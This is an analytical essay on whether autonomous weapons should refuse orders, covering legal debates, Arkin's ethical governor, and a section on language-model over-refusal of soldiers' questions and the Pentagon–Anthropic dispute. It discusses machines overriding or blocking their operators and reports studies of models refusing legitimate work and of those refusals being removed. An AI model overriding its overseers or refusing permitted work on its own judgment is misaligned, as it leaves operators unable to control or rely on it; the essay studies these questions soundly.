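In the third case, another machine orders a humanoid robot to secure a block full of enemy fighters and obtain information "by any means necessary". If the robot cannot get the order clarified, it must refuse to use torture. Grimal and Pollard argue that the machine must rank treaties above military manuals in case national doctrine allows cruelty, as when lawyers in George W. Bush's administration narrowed the definition of torture. This is legally correct, but a government that redefines torture for its interrogators can do the same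 in its robots' software. Grimal and Pollard expect each state to program such machines according to its own practice.

In the fourth case, two nuclear powers are at war and the president of one orders a nuclear strike. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. A machine on the submarine would refuse if the target was the civilian population. If the target was a military base, it would also check whether another weapon could achieve a similar result. If one could, it would block the launch at least until it had more information.

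A machine that applied only the American rule would probably allow the second order. The International Court of Justice left open in 1996 whether every use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful, so the order might not be manifestly unlawful. A machine that followed the German model would almost always block the order. Grimal and Pollard think a check is most useful high in the chain of command, before the order reaches several launch crews who may respond differently.

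They give two different answers on how the submarine's machine should refuse. In discussing the case, they favour passive refusal, which they describe as "a word of caution", but in their conclusion they write that a machine should abort a nuclear launch if its checks raise any "red flags". With communications down, a passive refusal leaves the decision to the submarine commander, while an abort takes it away.

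### The comparison with anti-stall systems

Grimal and Pollard compare robot refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose if the pilot has raised it too far. They call such overrides "nothing but a positive", although they mention the Boeing 737 MAX in a footnote. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor caused the anti-stall software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

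A weapon that can refuse to fire is safer than the Boeing 737 MAX software in one respect. The software moved the aircraft, whereas a weapon that refuses only holds its fire. Wrongly holding fire is usually less harmful than wrongly firing, except in a defensive gun.

In another respect, the comparison makes refusal look easier to defend than it is. An anti-stall system measures the angle of the wing against the air, and everyone on board wants to avoid a stall. A weapon that judges proportionality has nothing so definite to measure, and its operator may sincerely disagree with its judgment.

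The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a better guide to design than the optimistic version of the analogy. A single bad sensor reading was enough to make the software act against pilots who were right. A weapon that can refuse orders would need to check a surprising reading against a second source before acting on it, and its operators would need to know how it might fail.

### Unlawful, mistaken and needlessly harsh orders

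A weapon might have grounds to refuse an order that is unlawful, based on a mistake, or lawful but needlessly harsh. An order to strike a yard is unlawful if the operator knows that it contains only schoolchildren. If the operator doesn't know about the children, the order is based on a mistake. If the only person there is an enemy soldier asleep beside a broken launcher, killing him may well be lawful but serve little purpose.

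Mistakes probably matter most, at least in armies that seldom order crimes. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, cites Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Larry Lewis's estimate that it caused 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The soldier's duty to disobey does little to prevent these deaths, since an order is not manifestly unlawful to someone who shares the mistake behind it. The duty to cancel an attack when the facts turn out to be different is more relevant. Refusing a mistaken order is hardly disobedience, because most operators would withdraw the order once they knew of the mistake.

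People disagree about whether a machine would handle unlawful orders better than a soldier. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a weapon incapable of moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller replies that programmers could prevent a weapon from attacking any target it classifies as civilian, whatever its operator commands. He adds that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. He cites a monitoring project that listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

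Those figures show that many people obey criminal orders, but not how many refuse, because refusals leave few traces. Grimal and Pollard explain that soldiers might hesitate to disobey because they fear a court-martial or being called cowards by their comrades, and cannot be sure that a court will support them. A machine has none of these fears. But a government that wants civilians dead is unlikely to buy weapons that refuse to kill them, or to leave the rule switched on. The rule would do the most good when an officer gives a criminal order in an army that generally obeys the law.

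### When the law permits more killing than people choose to do

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, also international lawyers, raise a problem that would remain even if weapons obeyed the law perfectly. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. Shany and Shereshevsky recall stories the philosopher Michael Walzer collected about soldiers who chose not to shoot. One comes from George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but saw him as a "fellow-creature".

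Shany and Shereshevsky's essay *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* describes the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. Armies often do less harm than the law allows, whether out of pity, for political reasons or for no apparent reason. Suppose an army could lawfully kill a hundred enemy soldiers in a battle, but its troops kill seventy. A weapon instructed to attack every lawful target it finds would kill all hundred if it could. A war fought with such weapons might therefore cause more deaths despite involving fewer crimes.

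Shany and Shereshevsky also argue from dignity. They say people need to feel that others' choices can still change what happens to them, and a soldier facing a machine loses even the hope that someone will decide not to fire. They accept that autonomous weapons might still be justified if they greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that weapons that sometimes held back from lawful attacks would weaken the objection, but they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

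The argument about numbers depends on what orders the weapon has. A commander can tell it to attack only launchers, or to spare soldiers who are withdrawing, and it will then attack fewer targets than the law allows. But the commander cannot foresee the man with the trousers. A weapon that refuses only unlawful orders would not spare him, though a human operator might. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their objection generally does not apply where software recommends targets and a person decides whether to attack. Their objection is therefore a better reason to keep a human in the loop than to let weapons refuse orders.

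### Heller's reply

Heller wrote before Shany and Shereshevsky but answers earlier arguments of the same kind. He thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his anger. In one of their examples, children point toy guns at a soldier, who notices their mother's fear and realises they are playing. Heller changes the soldier to a recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die, and the children to fifteen-year-old boys, with fighting all around them. This soldier is much more likely to shoot. Heller still accepts that in some situations only a human is likely to comply with the law.

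On mercy, he points out that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see anyone to pity. Statistics from Vietnam suggest that about 90 per cent of soldiers fire at the enemy in combat. Mercy can also get people killed. In another of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War saw a German soldier enjoying the spring day and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

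Heller's case is strong against anyone who expects people under fire to perceive and reason reliably, and the experiments on automation bias support it. It is weaker against Shany and Shereshevsky, who need only show that people sometimes hold back, and that restraint can come from a commander's decision as well as a soldier's pity. But their evidence for this is mostly stories. Neither side measures how much lawful killing armies forgo, so we can't tell from this debate how much harsher a perfectly lawful machine would make a war.

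### Which refusals need agency

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous systems could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Refusal is central to his design. Communications of the ACM reports that the robot would explain why it was refusing to engage a target, and that two people would have to sign off before it could fire. The legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy, whom Grimal and Pollard quote, holds that soldiers who disobey an unlawful order must exercise "agency" and "engage in nuanced reasoning". If so, a machine that only applies rules may be unable to disobey as a soldier does.

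Whether Krupiy's objection succeeds depends on why the weapon refuses. To catch a mistake, a drone needs accurate perception and a record of the operator's assumptions. If the order describes an empty yard and the camera shows twenty people, the drone can detect the mismatch without any moral understanding.

Some unlawful orders are simple for a machine to recognise. A drone can compare coordinates with a list of hospitals faster than any soldier, and it needs no agency to do so. Others are harder for a machine than for a person. Any recruit knows that shooting prisoners is a crime, but a weapon must first recognise that the men in front of it are prisoners, perhaps only from how they stand and who is guarding them. In the philosophy journal Existenz, Schieman argues that following laws is harder than it looks, because rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning and applying them requires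 wide-ranging reasoning. Judging proportionality involves all of these difficulties. A weapon might still refuse an order when the expected harm exceeded a limit its commander had set, but the commander would have done the nuanced reasoning.

Refusing an order requires agency most when the order is needlessly harsh, if what matters about mercy is that someone chose it. Programmers could write a rule against shooting half-dressed men, and it might save lives. But the programmers would have made the choice, and a weapon that held its fire because of their rule would be following one order instead of another.

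## How a weapon that never refuses could be ethical

If a rule against shooting half-dressed men is just another human order, a military might do better to build a weapon that never refuses and improve the orders it gives. This is the first of Holland Michel's two options. Such a weapon doesn't have to be ethical by itself, any more than a rifle does. Its defenders have to show that people can reliably use it ethically when nothing in the weapon will stop them.

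### The case for obedience

A weapon that always obeys leaves responsibility with people. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016), who defended the Pentagon's revised directive seven years later, sets out the argument that critics mistake autonomous weapons, which are tools, for agents. Whoever launches one must still make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly. A military could also hold commanders accountable for what their weapons do, as it does for crimes by their units, which would give them a strong incentive to use only weapons they trust in a given situation. But Horowitz doubts that it would be fair to blame a commander for a malfunction, and he notes that no individual had to answer for the Patriot's malfunction in 2003. Obedience may make it easier to identify who is responsible, but someone still has to hold that person to account.

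Obedience also lets other people plan. Suppose a rescue helicopter must fly past the walled yard at 10:30 to collect wounded soldiers, and its crew is relying on the drone to destroy the rocket launcher before then. If the drone refuses at 10:20, the crew may find out too late to turn back. A careful commander would make the helicopter wait for confirmation, since a drone can also miss or break down. But armies can estimate how often a fuse fails much better than how often software will refuse a strike in a place nobody has seen.

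A predictable weapon can still hit the wrong place. The Israeli Harpy, for example, loiters over an area and dives into a certain type of radar. Horowitz observes that it will destroy that radar on top of a school as readily as on a military base, but that it runs no complicated algorithm that would make it inherently unpredictable. A commander who knows where the radars are can use it safely, but without that knowledge may hit the school even when the weapon works as designed. The Harpy is predictable mainly because it is simple. An obedient drone that uses modern AI to recognise its targets could be about as hard to predict as one that refuses.

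The remaining argument is that an enemy can't exploit refusals if the weapon never refuses. An enemy who learned that a drone holds its fire near children could put child-sized dummies beside every launcher. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives an example of such deception, in which a ground robot reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it has found only cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A person might recognise the dummies as fake, and even if some people didn't, the enemy couldn't count on the same response every time.

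This argument is weaker than it looks. The cardboard truck also fools a weapon that never refuses, which then fires at it. An enemy who hides behind real civilians already constrains any force that obeys the law, because the operator must take those civilians into account. Making the weapon always obey would only prevent the enemy from stopping a strike by triggering a rule that nobody can set aside, and letting the operator override a refusal would mostly prevent that too.

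The case for obedience is weakest when the danger comes from the people who give the orders. A robot would not hold its fire out of pity, as Orwell did, so an officer who wants to commit a crime would find it more useful than a soldier. A weapon that never refuses therefore needs some external protection against bad orders, and designs differ in where they put it.

### Leaving all judgement to the operator

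In the simplest design, the weapon checks that an order is genuine and that it can carry the order out, then fires. The operator does everything else. Before attacking the launcher, the operator looks at a live picture of the yard, notices the playground, and waits until the children have gone home. If a child comes back, the operator calls off the strike.

That works because this operator has one drone, a working radio link and plenty of time. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes three situations in which people struggle to keep real responsibility for a machine. One person may have to supervise many machines at once, as with a swarm. The machine may act faster than anyone can follow, as when it counters a cyberattack. Or it may do so little for so long that its overseers stop paying attention, as with an uncrewed vessel on an undersea patrol. Devitt adds that people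 who can't keep up with a fast system may hold back from intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, to avoid blame for the result.

A military could respond by not using its weapons in these situations. It could give each operator only as many drones as one person can watch, and launch none without a dependable link. Such a force would probably be ethical, at least if its officers were. But it would lose much of the reason for buying autonomous weapons, which Devitt thinks may be most effective at speeds that don't suit human thought.

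### Setting limits in advance

In another design, the commander makes the judgement before launch, deciding which targets the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The weapon then operates within those limits. A simple example is a captain who switches on a ship's gun for an hour in an empty stretch of sea.

Devitt proposes a fuller version called the advance control directive, modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The directive would govern an autonomous system during a set period in which people can't communicate with it or intervene. It would describe the system, including its sensors and weaknesses, and the conditions in which it can operate. It would list the missions allowed, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who is accountable for which behaviour, the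 safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and what records the system must keep.

The planning matters as much as the document. A commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down fast systems so that people could examine each decision and speeding up slow ones to hold their attention. For the drone over the yard, the group might run a hundred simulated approaches and find that it often fails to detect people in deep shade. The commander could then forbid attacks there after three in the afternoon, or choose another weapon.

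Once the system is on its own, Devitt writes, it "will not be capable of changing its mind". It compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, acts as the directive prescribes, and provides its records when contact resumes. The manufacturer is responsible for the functions it designed, and the commander for the behaviour the directive authorised. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using the system. But commanders can bear this responsibility only if they had complete information when they made the decision. A commander who signed after hearing a selective account of the risks would be like a patient who consented to an operation without being told what it might do.

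The best evidence against the idea also comes from medicine. Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but that a wealth of evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. War is no easier to predict, and at Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British. Devitt answers that a machine can do less than a person, so planners may be able to cover a small set of its functions well enough. That is plausible for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship, but much less so for a drone searching a town. Devitt does not argue that militaries should use such weapons, only that any justified use should have a directive.

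### When two orders conflict

Limits set in advance seem to give the same protection as a refusal, without the weapon having to disobey an order. This works only as long as later orders don't conflict with those limits.

At 09:00 the commander forbids all strikes within 200 metres of civilians. At 11:00 an operator learns that the enemy is about to move the launcher and orders the drone to destroy it. The drone's camera picks up a family 120 metres away. If the drone declines the order because the commander's limit ranks higher, that is still a refusal. If it obeys the operator, the limit does not protect the family.

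One reply is that the commander outranks the operator, so the 11:00 order was never valid, and a weapon that never refuses only has to carry out valid orders. This settles the simple case, and armies already work this way, since a lieutenant can't cancel a colonel's order. In harder cases, the answer depends on which rule the designer chose.

| Who orders the strike at 11:00 | The higher rank prevails | The latest order prevails | The limit stands until someone with authority lifts it |
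|---|---|---|---|
| An operator below the commander | Holds fire | Fires | Holds fire |
| The commander who set the limit | No answer, because the rank is the same | Fires | Holds fire until the commander lifts the limit |
| A general who has never heard of the limit | Fires | Fires | Holds fire until the general lifts the limit |

Requiring someone to lift the limit seems best. It makes a forgetful commander or an uninformed general think about the civilians before anyone fires, and it may take only a few seconds. But it works because the weapon at first doesn't carry out an order from a person who is entitled to give it. A defender of obedience can say that the general's order becomes valid only when the general has lifted the limit. That is a reasonable way to write the rules, but the drone still didn't fire when the general first told it to.

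This still differs from a veto, because every limit in the drone comes from a person in the chain of command, and someone in that chain can always remove it. The limit therefore guards well against haste, ignorance, and crimes by junior operators, but it doesn't stop a general who knows about the family and lifts the limit anyway.

Rank and authorisation rules also settle only conflicts over what people want, so they can't resolve a disagreement about what the drone's camera shows. Suppose the operator accepts the limit but believes that the people near the launcher are its crew, while the drone's software classifies them as a family. If the drone relies on its own classification, it needs the same perception as a weapon that refuses, and it can make the same errors. If it relies on the operator's, the limit fails whenever the operator is mistaken, and mistakes probably kill more civilians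 than criminal orders do. A military can decide beforehand whose classification counts, but choosing the drone's makes it less obedient, and choosing the operator's weakens the limit's protection.

Devitt's directives partly avoid the problem because they are meant for periods without contact. If the link is down at 11:00, the operator's order never arrives, and the drone has only the 09:00 limit to follow. Conflict can still arise when contact returns. It can also arise within the directive, if one line requires the drone to destroy the launcher by noon and another forbids strikes near civilians. The planners can at least find and rank conflicting lines before launch, when they have time to debate them.

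### A weapon that warns but obeys

In a third design, the weapon has the perception it would need to refuse, but it cannot refuse. When its camera picks up the family, the drone shows the operator the family and the commander's limit, then does what the operator decides.

The designer has to choose whether the drone holds its fire until the operator confirms the order or fires after ten seconds unless the operator cancels. Waiting for confirmation prevents the strike if the operator is distracted, but it comes close to a refusal that the operator can override. The timer stays closer to obedience, but it protects the family only if someone reads the warning in time.

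The wording of the warning matters too. If a message says the drone is "95 per cent confident" of having found civilians, Devitt explains, that figure describes how well the picture fits the software's model, not necessarily the world. However precise it sounds, it may mean little in fog or against decoys. Devitt recommends giving a range so that people can tell how strong the evidence is, but warns that uncertainty can make commanders hesitate. Research that Devitt cites found that training people on uncertain information, without time pressure, helped them decide faster later.

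A warning is useless if the link fails and nobody receives it, so the best never-refusing weapon would probably combine warnings with an advance directive. While in contact, the drone would warn the operator but carry out every valid order it received. Out of contact, it would attack nothing within 200 metres of anyone it could not identify as a combatant. If the camera detected the family, they would be fairly safe from both a careless operator and a jammed radio, but not from an operator who read the warning and fired anyway. Sometimes that operator will have information the drone lacks, for instance that the figures are dummies. At other times the warning will only provide evidence for a trial.

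### Language models that refuse military questions

All these designs assume that a weapon refuses only what its military has set it to refuse. That may not be true of software built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because developers usually train such models to decline requests that seem dangerous.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models refuse soldiers' questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, and the researchers put them to 31 public models and 3 military ones. They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined for reasons of safety or policy, and as a deflection if it gave only a generic answer or changed the subject. They separately counted cases where the model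 lacked the information. The public models refused between 25.8 and 98.2 per cent of the questions, and deflections across all the models ranged from 0 to 21.3 per cent.

The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model was likely to decline, so these figures don't mean that models refuse most military questions. The public models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models, and all three military models in the study are its own. The company stands to gain if armed forces conclude that general-purpose models refuse too much. Still, the researchers reported a result unfavourable to the company, that its military adaptation of an OpenAI model refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, almost the same as the original's 97 per cent. They then removed most of the refusals, with a small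 average drop in performance on other military tasks.

The study tested how models answer questions, and none of them controlled a weapon. A soldier may need to understand a terrorist tactic to defend against it. A model that refuses to explain the tactic hasn't detected a breach of the law of war, and has probably just reacted to the subject. A 98 per cent refusal rate on such questions therefore doesn't show that a drone running the same model would spare the family near the launcher, or that it would hold its fire when it should attack.

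The results matter for anyone who wants an obedient weapon. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a legitimate question from a soldier, but their model shows that military training does not necessarily remove existing refusals. A weapon built this way could refuse orders even though no officer asked for that. Deflection would be more worrying, because a drone that partly carried out an order might leave its operator unsure what it had done. But refusals are also easy to remove, which is a problem for people who hope they will restrain a government, since a government that controls the model may be able to take them out.

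### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, fought over a different kind of limit. Neither side disputes the account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

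On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

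The Pentagon objected to any supplier setting the limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, later defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

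The two sides may have been closer on the weapons themselves. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei objected to weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. But a drone that finds its own targets after a soldier launches it arguably involves a human in Parnell's sense, and might still fall under Anthropic's restriction.

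Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3:47 that afternoon, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, writing that the company would not "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company out of defence contracts. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the action was not legally sound and that the company would go to court.

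The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern, which the crew of the rescue helicopter would share, about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

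Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop, October). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

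A supplier's refusal works differently from a weapon's, though Hegseth's word "veto" makes them sound alike. Anthropic declined a whole category of use months before anyone could have given an order, and the Pentagon could turn to another company, whereas a weapon declines a single order when the operator may have nothing else within reach. The restriction was also what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If an officer had broken the contract and connected Claude to a drone, the usage policy would not have stopped the drone from firing.

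In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. This incident is closer to a weapon's refusal than the contract is, and it better matches the appeals court's fear of a model that stops in the middle of an operation. The government can fairly reply that a company able to write limits into a contract could also train them into a model, and it told the California court that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. But it conceded to the same court that Claude was not inherently riskier than other "black box" AI models. FitzGerald and colleagues found refusal rates above 90 per cent in models from both OpenAI and Amazon, so a supplier that accepts every lawful use in its contract may still deliver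 a model that refuses.

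## How a weapon could be built to refuse

Refusals like these are a side effect of training a model for civilian use. A military that wants a weapon to refuse particular orders has to build that ability in. It can write rules and have software check each attack against them, or train a neural network on examples until the network refuses the attacks it should.

The best-known design with written rules is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin developed at Georgia Tech with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan on a US Army grant. They tested it only in simulation. The same project surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reported that 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties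 or thirties who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of wider opinion. Americans and people with more experience of firearms were less willing to grant the right.

### One cycle of the governor

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it largely a "bolt-on" component, which suggests that a manufacturer could add it to an existing weapon without redesigning the rest. It considers an attack only while a person has authorised lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. It then works through these steps:

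1. The control software proposes an attack. The governor can't propose one itself.
2. A program turns data from the sensors, the map and other sources into plain statements, such as "target within kill zone" (an area where the commander allows attacks) or "target near a medical facility". It does this afresh for every proposal.
3. The perception software assigns the target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a number for how certain it is. If the number is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the weapon may not fire, though it may move to get a better look.
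4. The governor compares the statements with every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
5. It looks for at least one active obligation, meaning a rule that requires the attack. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
6. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of other damage. If there is none, it blocks the attack.

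An attack that passes every step goes ahead. Otherwise, the governor blocks it and the weapon continues its mission. The system reports which rule prevented the attack to the operator and the planning software.

In symbols, the governor permits an attack only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and D ≤ Dmax(n). λ is the certainty about the target, and τ is the threshold. D is the expected damage to everything other than the target, and Dmax(n) is the most damage that a target of military necessity n can justify.

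Each rule is a short record with a description for human readers, its source in the law of war or the rules of engagement, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula for the software. Rules from the law of war are stored permanently, and changing them requires a special permission with two keys. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are stored temporarily.

Suppose the drone sent against the rocket launcher in the walled yard had a governor. If the commander had written a prohibition on attacks near schools, and the map or the camera supplied the statement "target near a school", the cycle would end at the fourth step. Without that prohibition, the children would count only at the last step, as expected casualties weighed against the value of the launcher.

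### Why an attack must be required as well as allowed

The fifth step is needed because the law of war doesn't require anyone to kill. Even if an attack breaks no rule and is presumably lawful, somebody has to want it. The governor therefore looks for a "human-generated obligation" to engage the target, according to Communications of the ACM. In Arkin's design these obligations come only from the rules of engagement. A truck inside the kill zone may be a lawful target, but if nobody has ordered attacks on trucks, the drone leaves it alone.

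The requirement also limits the harm from forgotten rules. If a commander forgets to enter an obligation, the drone holds its fire when it should attack. A forgotten prohibition is more dangerous, because an attack that nothing forbids passes the fourth step automatically. Even then, the drone can attack only what somebody has told it to attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky worried about a weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds. The governor partly addresses that worry, but how far it does so depends on how the obligation is worded. In Arkin's simulation, one obligation simply required the drone to engage enemy convoys. A drone with that instruction would not spare a withdrawing convoy, although a human crew might.

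This system treats an operator's order to attack as an obligation, and prohibitions always outrank obligations. The component that checks the weapon's own proposals can therefore also refuse a person's order, although Arkin designed a way for people to override it.

### The funeral

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that flew a fixed route over two kill zones. Its mission was to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. To give the governor something to block, the team set the control software to attack every enemy target it identified.

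In one kill zone, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, a scene that Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event. The control software proposes an attack. The evidence includes that the target is inside the kill zone, that the software has identified it with enough certainty, that it is a group of soldiers, and that it is near a cemetery, which the team counted as a cultural landmark. Being near a landmark triggers a prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule it applied.

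The rule takes no account of mourning, even though the outcome looks humane. It would not have protected the soldiers if they had buried their comrade in a field that no map marked as a cemetery. The rule is also broader than its description, which says only that it protects cultural property from attack. The formula forbids attacking any identified target *near* cultural property. A military might have good reasons for the wider rule, but an enemy who learned of it could park launchers beside monuments. At least a lawyer who reads the formula can see the discrepancy and ask the programmers to fix it.

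### The convoy and the taxi

In the other kill zone the drone finds an enemy convoy. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the instruction to engage convoys supplies the obligation. The result therefore depends on the proportionality search, for which the team invented these figures:

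| Weapon | Chance of destroying a convoy of 2–4 vehicles | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The drone carries four Hellfires and two GBU-12s. The search begins with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and goes through the positions from which it would destroy the convoy. It rejects any position that breaks a prohibition, for example because the hospital would be inside the radius of structural damage. For the remaining positions it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, and it keeps the one with the least of both. It then checks whether the importance of the target justifies that much harm:

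| Military necessity of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The team gave targets in this area a necessity of 2, although it also described the convoy's necessity as moderate. The table permits low collateral damage at either level. The search finds a position from which the bomb would damage neither building, but none that would spare every civilian. The governor permits the strike, which may kill the people in the taxi.

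The governor would have blocked the same strike if somebody had entered a 1 instead of a 2. In the Robohub interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin explains that a person, not the software, assigns the military necessity of a target. So the safety of the people in the taxi depends largely on a judgement that somebody made before the drone found the convoy, and perhaps before anyone knew there would be a taxi.

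As the team wrote it, the search starts with the strongest weapon and stops at the first one that gives an acceptable result, so here it never tries the Hellfire. The missile's radius of harm to civilians is a hundredth of the bomb's, and it might well have spared the taxi, but it is also much less likely to destroy the convoy. If each missile had an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so, firing all four would succeed about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single bomb. A commander could reasonably choose the bomb. But whenever the strongest weapon passes, the search skips the comparison of weapons that the duty to take precautions requires.

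### What the governor takes for granted

The governor's logic depends on the output of the perception software. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a weapon could tell targets apart accurately, though they acknowledged in 2016 that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected better sensors and faster processing to solve the problem eventually. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers were more sceptical in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (2018), writing that the software in existing weapons could recognise large objects such as tanks, radars and missile batteries, but could not assess their surroundings, including whether civilians were present.

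Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2018, and a modern camera might well recognize the playground. Their argument about training data holds up better. If people can't tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, nobody can label those photographs correctly to teach a machine the difference.

The algorithm has a related weakness. A prohibition blocks an attack only if the evidence shows that it applies, so the governor in effect treats anything the drone has not detected as absent. If the camera misses the children, the statement "civilians near the target" is never generated, and the governor permits the attack. The certainty threshold doesn't help, because it applies only to identifying the target. The drone may identify a launcher with 99 per cent certainty and still fail to detect the people standing behind it. A designer could instead require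 positive evidence that the yard is empty. That would reduce the number of attacks the governor wrongly permits, but it might also prevent nearly every attack in a town, where a drone can rarely see into every doorway.

The damage figures are a smaller problem, since the team said they were hypothetical and a military could substitute measured ones. But plausible figures can easily mislead. In the team's table, the GBU-12 can harm civilians at four times the distance at which it damages buildings, so keeping the apartment block outside the 500-foot radius doesn't guarantee that the people in it are safe. The search also counts expected casualties, which the team reported would stay low, but that estimate rests on the same hypothetical figures.

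Proportionality is harder to repair. Somebody has to decide how many deaths count as "low", and the prototype's table treats necessity levels 3 and 4 identically. At level 5 it permits even high collateral damage, so it blocks no attacks on the most important targets, although the law sets a limit for every target. A more careful table could fix these faults, but it would still set in advance how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a convoy, when the answer may depend on whether the convoy is carrying shells or food. Ganascia and colleagues doubt that anyone can extract concrete, objective criteria from either distinction or proportionality.

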